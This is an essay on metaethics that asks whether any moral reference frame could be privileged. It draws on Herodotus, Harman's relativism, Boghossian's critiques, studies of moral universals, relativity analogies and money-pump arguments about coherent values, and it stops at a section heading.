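# Privileged moral reference frames: what it would take for one value system to be better than others

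## What is a moral reference frame, and what would make one privileged?

A value system is a set of standards for ranking actions or outcomes from better to worse. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, and the unwritten code of a village are both examples. People disagree about right and wrong partly because they hold different value systems. Philosophers have long argued over whether any value system is better than the others in a sense that goes beyond being preferred by the people who hold it. This question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.

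The Greek historian Herodotus gives an early example (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920). The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat their fathers' dead bodies. They answered that no price would. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what would make them willing to burn the bodies, and they cried out that he should not speak of anything so horrid. Herodotus concluded that if all nations had to choose the best customs, each would examine them and choose its own.

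The Greek code and the Callatian code are two moral reference frames. A moral reference frame, or frame for short, is a value system treated as the standard relative to which a moral judgement is true or false. "Eating one's dead father is wrong" is true relative to the Greek frame and false relative to the Callatian one. Gilbert Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, uses "moral framework" in nearly this way. He holds that an act is right or wrong only in relation to some framework, much as a thing moves only in relation to some background. In his example, Jack, whose framework is vegetarian, says that eating meat is morally wrong, and Jill, whose framework is not, says that it isn't. Harman counts both judgements as true.

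His definition is stricter in one respect, because a moral framework counts as a person's own only if that person has strong reasons to follow its demands. The plainer notion of a frame omits this requirement, because whether anyone has reason to follow a given frame is part of what is in dispute. A privileged frame is one that is better than its rivals by some standard other than how well it rates by its own values.

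### Three senses of "better"

A Greek who says that burning the dead is better than eating them may mean only that it is better by Greek standards. That is true, and a Callatian can agree with it while also saying, just as truly, that eating the dead is better by Callatian standards.

The Greek may instead mean that burning is better by a standard that both peoples hold. Perhaps both peoples in the story accepted a duty to honour dead fathers and differed only about how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), in a revision of June 2026, describes a common objection of this kind to the claim that societies disagree deeply. The objection is that an apparent clash of values may be one value applied in different circumstances, or combined with different beliefs about, say, the soul. In such cases the facts could settle the dispute, and relativists can accept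 that people who share a framework often do settle their disputes. But the verdict would apply only to people who share the standard, and not to a third people who regarded corpses as refuse.

Another view is that one practice is better whatever anyone accepts. Matti Eklund discusses a position of this kind, which he calls ardent realism, in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). It rests on the idea that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting, as Nicholas Drake explains in his *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"* (2020). On this view, burning could be the better practice even if every human being came to prefer the other. Sharon Street rejects the view in a passage quoted in Justin Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). She writes that when two communities use "good" for different things, there is "no standard independent of all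 of our and their evaluative attitudes" to determine whose sense is better.

People don't always distinguish the last two senses in ordinary speech. Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people are more likely to say only one side of a moral disagreement can be right when they think the two sides share a culture than when one side is from a very different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people who seem to believe in objective morality may be tacitly assuming a shared framework. If so, the common conviction that somebody must be right is fairly weak evidence for a standard that holds regardless of what anyone accepts.

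Four metaethical positions give different accounts of such a standard. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes or frame. If it is correct, the natural candidate for a privileged frame is the one whose rankings match those truths, though people would still have to find out which frame that is. Moral relativism, as David Wong (1998) puts it in *Moral relativism*, is the doctrine that there is "no single true or most justified morality", so right and wrong hold only relative to a frame. People can still be mistaken under relativism, for instance about what the fundamental standards of their own frame imply. Error theory holds that moral judgements are claims about objective moral facts, and that all of them are false. No frame could then be privileged by being true, so any privilege would need another basis. Constructivism holds that moral claims are true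 when a suitable procedure, such as agreement among rational people under fair conditions, would yield them. The choice of procedure then matters a great deal, since different procedures could yield different frames.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, critics of relativism argue that without a non-relative standard, nobody has a basis for criticising the conventions of their own culture or for judging one society better than another. Most relativists reply that these judgements don't need a non-relative standard. That reply is plausible when people judge by their own frame or a shared one. It is harder to see how it could cover a dissident who rejects her society's fundamental standards and believes she is right to do so.

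### Why self-approval is not enough

If a frame were privileged because it ranked itself first, every nation's frame would be privileged on Herodotus's account. The obvious fix also fails, as an invented example shows.

Suppose three people each hold a different frame. The holder of Welfare wants as much happiness as possible, the holder of Liberty wants people to run their own lives, and the holder of Custom wants people to follow their ancestors' practices. Each person scores every frame from 0 to 10 for how good it would be if everybody lived by it. A fourth person, whose frame is Honour, joins later.

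| Scores from the holder of | Welfare | Liberty | Custom | Honour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Liberty | 7 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Custom | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Honour (joins later) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| *Average from the other holders, without Honour* | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | – |
| *Average from the other holders, with Honour* | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Three of the four holders put their own frame first, so self-approval doesn't single out one frame. The holder of Honour doesn't put his own first, because he thinks that people who chase honour end up with less of it than people who quietly keep to custom.

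We could fix this by ignoring each holder's score for their own frame and choosing the frame the others rate highest. Among the first three frames, that is Welfare. When the holder of Honour joins, Custom rises from last place to first, even though the first three people haven't changed their scores. A fifth person who gave Liberty 10 and the rest 0 would put Liberty ahead of Welfare, Custom and Honour. The winner therefore depends on which frames are on the list, and anyone can add to the list by inventing another frame. If we included only frames that people hold, the best morality would depend on who happens to be alive. Averaging the scores also assumes that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another and that each frame deserves equal weight, and a defender of Custom has no obvious reason to accept either assumption.

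Derek Baker's *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter* sets out a general form of this difficulty that David Copp gave in 1997. Copp was writing about what a person ought to do overall, but his argument also applies to frames. In his example, the mythical Gyges can make himself king by murdering the present one. Gyges ought to do it by the standard of self-interest but not by the standard of morality. Each standard is also the more important one by its own measure. To say which is more important overall, one needs some standpoint from which to compare them.

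Let S be the supposedly supreme standard, and let R be the standard by which S ranks first. If R is S, then S ranks first by its own criteria, as morality and self-interest each can. Baker remarks that "Self-endorsement is unimpressive." If R is a different standard, its ranking matters only if R is itself the most important standard, which contradicts the assumption that S is supreme.

James Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, reports a doubt about that last step. S might be supreme on how to act while R is supreme on how to justify S, which would not be a contradiction. A regress remains, because R's authority also needs explaining, and so does the authority of whatever explains it. Philosophers disagree about whether the regress is harmful.

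### What a test would have to do

Any proposed test of frames serves as R. Under the test, frames that have some property, such as freedom from internal conflict, count as better for having it. A test must meet three requirements to identify a privileged frame.

**Neutrality** is the requirement that holders of rival frames could accept the test without first giving up their frame. "Does the frame forbid eating the dead?" fails this requirement because no Callatian could accept it without giving up the Callatian outlook. Relativists suspect that every substantial test fails in the same way, though less obviously. They say that where frameworks differ fundamentally, no impartial third standpoint is available to every reasonable and well-informed person. Kant's followers have tried to derive morality from practical reason alone, and Aristotle's from human nature. But according to the Stanford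 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists usually find the debates over those arguments as hard to resolve as the moral conflicts themselves.

**Discrimination** is the requirement that the test rule out some frames and, ideally, leave only one. The test "Does the frame rank some actions or outcomes above others?" is neutral but fails this requirement, because every value system passes it by definition.

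**Authority** is the requirement that failing the test give the holder of a frame a reason to change it. Clarke-Doane cites an example of Eklund's in which two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods. One community's word picks out the more fundamental property, because the foods its members like all contain a certain chemical element. Anyone could check this difference between the communities, but it would be absurd to conclude that that community has better taste, or that the other should change its diet.

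Moral words may have the same problem. The review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a scenario in which two concepts have the same role, such as settling deliberation and supporting criticism, but apply to very different acts. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what follows if I know that I ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, incompatible thing, where ought* is an alternative concept resembling ought. Clarke-Doane concludes that knowing the facts about what one ought to do does not settle what to do. If he is right, even a frame that matched the moral facts might lack authority.

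It is also unclear what authority means. Baker challenges philosophers who say that one "ought" overrides the others. If they mean that people ought to heed it, he asks by which standard. If they mean that people will heed it, a strong enough desire would also count as overriding. The authority requirement is similarly ambiguous, because a "reason to change" may be a reason by standards the holder already accepts, which is much easier to supply, or a reason regardless of what she accepts.

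It is hard for a test of moral frames to be both neutral and able to rule some frames out. If the holders of every frame accept the test, that may be because all their frames already pass it, in which case it rules nothing out. If only some of them accept it, the others can object that it assumes the answer, for example that the Greeks have written their own frame into the rules.

The dilemma challenges each proposed test but doesn't prove that every test must fail. Someone can accept a test and still not pass it. Two shopkeepers can agree that accounts must balance, and an audit can then show that only one shopkeeper's accounts do. Likewise, someone might have always accepted a requirement without noticing that her value system violates it.

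There are also limits to the complaint that a test assumes the answer. People can reject a good test because of factual error, bad logic or prejudice, and believers in objective morality think such mistakes cause most moral disagreement. Alasdair MacIntyre has argued that a person can sometimes use her imagination to see that a rival tradition is rationally superior to her own, even though the two lack a common measure. If that happens, a comparison can have authority for her without starting from a neutral standpoint.

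Baker shares Copp's sceptical conclusion but points out a gap in his argument. Copp assumes that a standard can be supreme only if some standard ranks it first. Its supremacy might instead have no explanation, or it might rest on natural facts that are not themselves a standard. Brown allows that unexplained supremacy would seem to undermine Copp's argument, but he thinks that defenders of a supreme standard would do better to explain its supremacy. An explanation is especially important when comparing frames, because anyone can claim unexplained supremacy for their own. A Greek can call the supremacy of the Greek frame a basic fact, and a Callatian can do the same for the Callatian frame. One frame might still be privileged, but calling its supremacy basic doesn't help either of them tell which one it is.

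## Does the comparison with physics show that no moral frame is privileged?

Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 2 metres per second while the train travels along the track at 30 metres per second. She moves at 2 metres per second relative to the train and 32 relative to the ground. A driver keeping pace with her on a road beside the track measures her speed as zero. All three figures are correct, and there is no further fact about how fast she is really going. In *Relativism about Morality*, Paul Boghossian says that people before Galileo thought an object either moved or didn't. He says Galileo taught them that things move only relative to a frame of reference, and that no frame is more privileged than any other.

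Albert Einstein extended the lesson to time with a thought experiment. In one version, a train carriage 4 light-seconds long (a light-second is the distance light travels in one second) passes a platform at 60% of the speed of light. As a man in the middle of the carriage passes a woman on the platform, he sends a flash of light in both directions. By his measurements, the light reaches both end walls after 2 seconds. Light travels at the same speed for her as for him, but for her the back wall is moving towards the flash and the front wall is moving away from it, so by her measurements the light reaches the back wall after 1 second and the front wall after 4. Neither observer has made a mistake, because the two arrivals are simultaneous relative to the train and 3 seconds apart relative to the platform.

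Some moral relativists think that right and wrong work the same way. If they are correct, asking whether burning the dead is really better than eating them, apart from Greek or Callatian standards, is like asking how fast the passenger is really going.

### Harman's argument from moral diversity

Gilbert Harman compares morality to both motion and simultaneity. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* he presents relativism as a claim about what the world contains, and only secondarily about moral language. His main argument for it comes from a 1996 book, which *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* quotes and examines.

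Harman's argument starts from the observation that people have different moral frameworks and that some of their disagreements seem impossible to resolve. He thinks the most plausible explanation of this diversity supports the conclusion that "there is no single true morality", only many frameworks, none more correct than the others. It follows that no act is wrong independently of a moral framework. Harman still wants to keep moral talk, so he reinterprets it. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, he proposes that when we ask whether a judgement of the form "it would be morally wrong of P to D" is true, we should treat it as short for a longer one that begins "in relation to moral framework M".

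According to Stich's summary of what Harman told a seminar, some frameworks are themselves better than others, but only relative to a framework. Perhaps one framework is sometimes better than another relative to both, as in the earlier table, where the holders of Custom and Honour both judged Custom better. Harman's view allows no stronger privilege than this, and the ranking could still be reversed relative to a third framework.

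The doubtful step is from diversity to relativism. According to *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism*, Harman describes how a relativist might account for moral disagreement but never argues that this account is better than the alternatives. People can disagree permanently even about plain facts. In one of the paper's examples, John and Janice make opposite guesses about whether the population of Vancouver Island exactly a thousand years ago was odd or even. One of them is right, even though nobody can now find out which.

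A relativist may answer that John and Janice merely lack information, whereas some moral disputes would continue even if both sides knew everything relevant. The paper argues that this begs the question. If there are moral facts, a person who has missed one doesn't know everything relevant, so describing both sides as fully informed assumes that there are no such facts.

This is a good reply to someone who offers disagreement as proof of relativism, but it is less effective against Harman's more modest claim about what best explains disagreement. If careful people agreed about all the non-moral facts and still disagreed about what is wrong, a realist would need to explain why one side keeps missing the moral facts.

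### The Martians

Harman also has a thought experiment that doesn't depend on human diversity. He asks students to suppose that Martians land on Earth, that human weapons can't hurt them, that they don't care about us at all, and that they have no reason to refrain from harming us. Would it be wrong of them to harm us?

Some students say it wouldn't be wrong for the Martians to harm people. Others say it would, but withdraw the answer after conceding that the Martians have no reason to hold back. A third group stands by that answer. They thought Harman meant only that the Martians had no self-interested reason to hold back, and they don't see how anyone could lack a moral reason not to harm people. Harman takes an immediate "no" as strong evidence that a student is a relativist, and he is inclined to think that only relativists would withdraw a "yes". He thinks students who stand by a "yes"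 are very probably not relativists. He bases these exchanges on class discussions and gives no figures for how common each one is.

Harman's test assumes that moral demands apply only to people who have strong reasons to follow them. A student could accept this and still believe that a single morality binds all humans, because they all have reason to follow it. She would say that the Martians do nothing wrong, so the test would misclassify her.

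The Martian example supports agent relativism, the view that the wrongness of an act depends on features of the person who does it, such as what she can be brought to care about. The argument from diversity instead supports appraiser relativism, the view that wrongness depends on the moral outlook of whoever is judging. But even if agent relativism is true, one moral frame could still be correct. "Beings who cannot care about others do no wrong in harming them" could be an objective moral truth, and then the frame that contained it would be the correct one.

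The Martians do illustrate how hard it is to meet the requirement of authority. If they really have no reason to spare us, proving to them that their frame fails some test would not give them one. The students who hold out deny that any being could lack such a reason, and Harman's stipulation doesn't show that the students are wrong.

### How different are human moral codes?

Harman's argument also depends on moral codes differing, and anthropologists have tried to measure how much they do. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

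The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 ethnographic sources. These covered 60 societies from six regions of the world, chosen to represent humanity as well as possible. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The readers' initial agreement was moderate overall and poor for fairness, and they settled their differences by discussion. Of the 962 observations that remained, 961 presented the behaviour as morally good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people, among whom open theft could be admirable because it displayed dominance.

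Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies, the original 60 plus 196 others. They listed words associated with each kind of behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and used a program to count those words in 9,653 paragraphs. They used the earlier hand coding to estimate which values were present in which societies.

| Share of societies with evidence of the value | 60 societies, coded by hand | The same 60, by word count | 196 others, by word count |
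|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping the group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (by word count, bravery or generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The later figures deserve much less weight than the earlier ones. In the original sample, human readers found family values in 138 paragraphs. The word-count model flagged 579, and 469 of those were false positives. The method also doesn't distinguish a passage that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. Its results mainly show that ethnographers of most societies write about these subjects.

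Alfano and colleagues also read some of the passages themselves and found apparent counter-examples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting. Accounts of Bedouin, Greek and Pashtun communities described thefts that people admired for their daring. The researchers suggest that such cases reflect competition between the seven values rather than the rejection of any of them. This explanation fits the thefts better than it fits the !Kung.

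The result of 961 out of 962 still leaves room for a great deal of disagreement, because the categories were so broad. Curry and colleagues counted both seeking revenge and forgiving people who apologise as reciprocity. Their rule about property covered theft from one's own group "at least", and they note that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A society that demanded blood vengeance and kept slaves would therefore score the same on reciprocity and property as one that condemned both.

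The study also could not measure how societies rank these values when they conflict. The researchers had the impression that family came before the group in some places and after it in others. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

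The psychologist Paul Bloom comments that people also moralise matters that seem to have little to do with cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. The Greeks and Callatians would both have passed Curry's test and still disagreed about funerals.

So the evidence counts against unlimited variation in moral codes, but not against the more moderate diversity that Harman needs. It also suggests that self-interest may explain some moral disagreement, a possibility he would have to rule out. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work done, while the other player favored an equal split as fairer. If many moral disputes are like that, they are weak evidence about whether any frame is correct.

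### Relativism about simultaneity, but not about witches

Even if there are no absolute facts about right and wrong, relativism may not be the proper response. Boghossian (2011) points out in *The Maze of Moral Relativism* that when people stopped believing in witches, they didn't become relativists about them. They stopped talking about witches, except to describe what other people had believed. But when Einstein denied that there was absolute simultaneity, people were to keep talking about simultaneity, only relative to a frame.

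Boghossian's explanation is that relative simultaneity is still a kind of simultaneity and does something like the job absolute simultaneity was supposed to do. Being a witch according to the beliefs of Salem only means that people in Salem believed you were a witch, which is not a way of being one.

He thinks that morality resembles witchcraft in this respect. "Eating beef is wrong" is a claim about how people should behave, whereas "Eating beef is wrong relative to the moral code of the Hindus" only describes a code, so someone can accept it and still eat beef. The problem is that a moral code is a set of opinions about right and wrong, while a frame of reference in physics is not an opinion about motion. Relativising wrongness to a code therefore changes the subject from what people should do to what the code forbids.

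A relativist could make moral truth relative to something other than opinions, such as the circumstances of an act, but this would still leave absolute moral facts. For example, whether a driver ought to stop for a stranded motorist depends on whether anyone else is around to help, and the rule for each set of circumstances holds for everyone. Boghossian gives the same account of etiquette. Slurping noodles is rude at Buckingham Palace and polite in Xi'an because the same norm against needlessly offending one's hosts applies in both places.

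Harman's requirement about reasons offers a possible way out. On his definition, "that is wrong relative to your framework" implies that you have strong reasons not to do it, so it does more than describe a code. But if it is simply true that you have those reasons, then there are absolute facts about reasons, even if there are none about morality. If it is true only relative to some further set of standards, Boghossian can repeat his objection about those standards. Boghossian argues that everyone has to accept some absolute facts about rationality, namely about what people ought to believe given their evidence. Harman could perhaps accept absolute facts about reasons and remain a relativist about morality, but a frame's authority would then depend on facts that are not relative to any frame.

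If nothing is wrong, period, then a vegetarian who has never heard of relativism seems to say something false when she says that eating meat is wrong, period. Harman denies this, again by appealing to motion. People who have never thought about frames of reference still respond to motion relative to some obvious background, usually the ground. He thinks we can reasonably count their judgements as true when they describe that relative motion correctly, and he proposes to treat moral judgements the same way. Stich had complained that his grandmother would have no idea what it meant to assign truth conditions to a sentence. Harman replied that grandmothers are quite good at judging whether someone is right that a thing is moving.

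In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian doubts that this reinterpretation is as charitable as it seems. It avoids treating people as mistaken about the world only by treating them as mistaken about what makes their own thoughts true. He compares it to the way our ancestors spoke of the soul leaving the body at death. We could count them right by taking them to be reporting a loss of consciousness, but he thinks that would be absurd.

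Motion seems a better case for Harman than the soul is. Relative motion serves almost every purpose people had for absolute motion, including predicting collisions. Loss of consciousness is a much poorer substitute for the departure of a soul, because the soul was supposed to be a thing that could survive death. But this defence helps a moral relativist only if relative wrongness can also serve most of the purposes of wrongness, and Boghossian denies that it can.

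Other relativists leave moral claims as they are and make their truth relative instead. In Boghossian's example, Dora thinks that health care coverage ought to be universal and Norma denies it. They are disputing the same claim, which is true by Dora's standards and false by Norma's. Boghossian argues that if Dora accepts the claim, she must think that Norma is mistaken. Since Norma has reasoned correctly from her own standards, Dora must think that those standards are mistaken too, which amounts to treating her own as privileged. If Dora instead decides that both sets of standards are equally correct, it is hard to see what the two women disagree about, just as someone who says "it is morning" in the morning doesn't disagree with someone who says "it is afternoon" in the afternoon.

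This makes it difficult to hold moral views while believing that no frame is privileged, but it doesn't show that any frame is. Dora's confidence in her own standards is just approval of them, and Norma approves of hers as much. Boghossian's main conclusion is also conditional. He argues that people must accept that there are some absolute moral facts if they want to keep making moral judgements. They could avoid this conclusion by giving up moral judgement, though he doesn't recommend that.

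### Translation without agreement

Observers in physics can convert one another's measurements. To turn the passenger's speed relative to the train into her speed relative to the ground, an observer just adds 30. Einstein's theory replaces simple addition with a more complicated rule, which makes a noticeable difference at very high speeds, but the observer still needs to know only the relative motion of the two frames.

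They also agree, without any conversion, about some quantities, which physicists call invariants. One is the spacetime interval. For the two flashes arriving at the ends of the carriage, it is calculated as the square of the distance between the arrivals in light-seconds minus the square of the time between them in seconds. For the man on the train, the arrivals are 4 light-seconds apart and simultaneous, so the result is 16 − 0 = 16. For the woman on the platform, the light travelled 1 light-second one way and 4 the other, so the arrivals are 5 light-seconds and 3 seconds apart, and the result is 25 − 9 = 16. Any other observer in steady motion would also get 16. The observers are describing the same events, and the theory explains why their descriptions differ.

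No formula converts the verdicts of the Greek code into those of the Callatian one. Knowing that the Greeks think it right to burn the dead doesn't allow anyone to calculate what the Callatiae think of it. One has to find out. Someone who learns both codes can report both verdicts accurately, and everyone can agree that the reports are accurate. But suppose a Greek woman marries a Callatian man, and he dies. Their children can't both burn his body, as the Greek code requires, and eat it, as the Callatian code requires. Knowing what each code requires doesn't help them decide. The observers on the train and the platform never face this problem, because neither one's measurements require an action that the other's forbid.

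The cooperative rules that Curry and colleagues studied are common to the human societies in the sample, but that does not make them invariant in the way the spacetime interval is. It follows from the laws of physics that the interval is the same for every observer in steady motion, including any that nobody has thought of yet, whereas Harman's Martians need not accept any of the cooperative rules. The rules also would not settle the matter of the stolen sheep, since Confucius and Xunzi could both agree that family loyalty and respect for property are good and still disagree about the case.

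People's need for a way to settle their conflicts doesn't show that some moral frame is privileged, since they may not have what they need. But physicists lose nothing by treating the train and the platform as equals. If the children of the mixed marriage treated their parents' codes as equals, they would lose their only means of deciding what to do, unless they already favoured one code.

### Three ways to be a special frame

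Physics doesn't treat all frames as equal. A passenger with her eyes shut can't tell whether her train is standing at a platform or moving smoothly at a steady 30 metres per second, but she can tell when it brakes, because her cup slides forward although nothing has pushed it. The ordinary laws of motion hold in frames that aren't accelerating, known as inertial frames. In a braking carriage, they give the wrong answers unless one adds imaginary forces. Inertial frames are therefore privileged over accelerating ones, and Galileo's lesson that no frame is privileged applies only among inertial frames.

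For a long time it was reasonable to think that the laws of physics singled out one frame. Isaac Newton believed in an absolute space that was truly at rest. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was carried by a medium, the ether, and expected to detect the Earth's movement through it. They failed, and Einstein then showed that physics could do without the ether. The fact that people can measure speed from a train or a platform had never ruled out absolute rest. Moral relativists sometimes argue as though the existence of many moral frames were enough to show that none is privileged, but in physics that conclusion took experiments and a better theory.

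The surface of the Earth is special in a different way. Speed limits and maps use it because drivers and walkers want to know how they are moving relative to the ground. An astronomer plotting the orbits of the planets will prefer a frame centred on the Sun. Each frame is privileged for a purpose, and someone with another purpose has no reason to use it.

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe that fills all of space. Its rest frame is special because it stands out physically. An observer at rest in that frame finds the radiation almost exactly equally warm in every direction. The solar system moves relative to it at about 370 kilometres per second, so astronomers here find the radiation about 0.1 per cent warmer ahead and cooler behind. Beings anywhere could find the corresponding frame for their own region without knowing anything about human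 customs. But the laws of physics are the same in that frame as in any other inertial frame, and nobody who prefers a different one is making a mistake.

A moral frame could easily be special in the way the Earth's surface is. A code built on the seven cooperative rules might be the best one for people who have to live together, and they would have good reason to adopt it, though the invulnerable Martians would not.

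A moral frame could also be conspicuous, for example because most people hold it or because it can be written down most briefly. Holders of rival frames could all identify it, so a test for conspicuousness would do well on neutrality and discrimination. But the test would lack authority, because being popular or brief doesn't make a moral code better, just as a community doesn't have better taste because its favourite foods share a chemical element.

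Moral realists think a single frame is correct whatever anyone's purposes are, which is more like the privilege Newton claimed for absolute space. Inertial frames suggest a weaker possibility. Some requirement might apply to every value system simply because it is a value system, and it might rule out many of them but leave more than one. Coherence is a natural candidate, since a person whose values conflict can fail by her own standards.

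## Can coherence single out one value system?

People can usually dismiss criticism from a standard they don't share. Michael Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, points out that a club's rules depend on the interests of its members and a state's laws on the interests of some group within it. He thinks criticism from the standpoint of reason is different, because it applies to every possible agent that has beliefs and desires. In his simplest example, somebody tricks a fish into swimming toward what only looks like food. The fish wanted food and got none, so it failed by its own standard. A man who cares more about his health than about pleasure also fails by his own standard if the smell of a very unhealthy dish tempts him into eating it.

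Incoherence looks like a fault of the same kind. A person whose values conflict can't satisfy all of them, and a critic can point this out whatever values either of them holds. Philosophers have tried to prove that incoherence is a fault by using an argument called the money pump.

### The donor and the dealer

Suppose a donor can pay for one project in a village. She values saving lives, reaching many people and widening people's choices. She prefers whichever of any two projects does better on at least two of these three values.

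| | Saving lives | Reaching many people | Widening choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic (A) | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Well (B) | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| School (C) | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The clinic beats the well on lives and choices, the well beats the school on lives and numbers, and the school beats the clinic on numbers and choices. So she prefers the clinic to the well, the well to the school, and the school to the clinic.

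She already has a contract for the school. A dealer offers to exchange it for a contract for the well if she pays him £1,000, and she accepts because she prefers the well to the school. She then pays £1,000 to exchange the well for the clinic, and another £1,000 to exchange the clinic for the school. She now has the contract she started with and is £3,000 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. By her own standards, she would have done better to keep the school and the money.

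The usual reply is that she could avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If she knows what the dealer will offer, she can see that once she has the clinic she will pay to go back to the school, so accepting the second trade would leave her with the school and 3 poorer. She would rather have the well and be 1 poorer, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. She has then paid for something she prefers to what she had, which is no sign of irrationality.

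Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this reply to the standard pump and answers it by changing the offers. The dealer now announces three offers in advance and leaves as soon as she accepts one. He first offers to leave if she pays him 1, which lets her keep the school. If she refuses, he offers to swap the school for the clinic at no charge. If she refuses again, he offers to swap the school for the well, also at no charge.

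She reasons backwards from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers the well to the school. Refusing the clinic would therefore leave her with the well, so she would accept the clinic, which she prefers. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave her with the clinic. She prefers the school to the clinic, even at a cost of 1, so she pays. Yet she could have kept the school without paying by refusing all three offers.

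An earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that thinking ahead can't stop, provided the exploiter is persistent. But that pump relied on the assumption that the victim would go on trusting her own future rationality even after she had acted irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes this assumption by designing the offers so that whenever the victim chooses by thinking ahead, her choice ends the trading.

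The donor might instead be resolute, deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then sticking to her plan. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes, she will still prefer the well to the school, so refusing it means acting against her own preference. If making the plan has changed her preferences, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, which suggests that something was wrong with the cycle. She might also say she cares about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because whatever reasons she had for making the plan no longer apply.

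Gustafsson's answer to a donor who cares about keeping to her plans is weaker than his other answers. It assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options that are still open. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted on an online forum, objects that this amounts to denying that agents have memories. Some people value keeping their past resolutions, and some moral codes require it. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is substantially limiting what people can rationally care about.

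He thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on her luck in avoiding such a dealer, even if she is unlikely to meet one. The donor's difficulty also arises without a dealer. If she had to choose from all three projects at once, she would prefer another project to whichever one she chose. Her values don't guide her choice, and being resolute doesn't help her decide which plan to make.

### What the utility theorem proves

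Freedom from cycles is a modest requirement. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about a more demanding kind of coherence. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In the standard version, the preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
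- Transitivity: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when that chance is low enough.

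If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over its outcomes, where p(o) is the probability of outcome o. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all four conditions.

The theorem doesn't show that people ought to meet its conditions. Gustafsson tries to show this with further money pumps, but people with some value systems have grounds for resisting these arguments. A woman who thinks that liberty and welfare have no common measure may find neither of two policies better than the other, and may still find neither better after the first becomes slightly worse. This violates completeness. She could exchange the original first policy for the second, and then the second for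 the worse version of the first, without ever choosing something she found inferior to what she had at the time. But she doesn't have to make both exchanges, so Gustafsson needs a further principle requiring her to take precautions.

Continuity is even harder to defend as a neutral requirement. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. Similarly, a moral code might forbid risking an innocent person's life for a lesser good, however small the risk. Gustafsson objects that such people would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. He concedes that the principle behind this objection may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, and people who believe in absolute prohibitions may see nothing wrong with paying.

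Accepting all four conditions does not determine what a person should value. Suppose a benevolent ruler assigns utility 10 to a future in which all her subjects are healthy, 6 to one in which half are, and 0 to one in which none are. She prefers the middle future to a coin toss between the other two, because the toss has an expected utility of 5. A malevolent ruler with the opposite preferences assigns −10, −6 and 0. He prefers the coin toss, because its expected utility is −5, which is greater than −6.

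The same reversal works for any utility function u. The malevolent ruler prefers X to Y exactly when the benevolent one prefers Y to X, which is when Y has the higher expected value of u and X therefore has the higher expected value of −u. He is also maximising the expected value of a utility function, so his preferences meet all four conditions. These conditions alone therefore cannot rule out the malevolent ruler's preferences without also ruling out the benevolent ruler's.

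### More than one way to mend a value system

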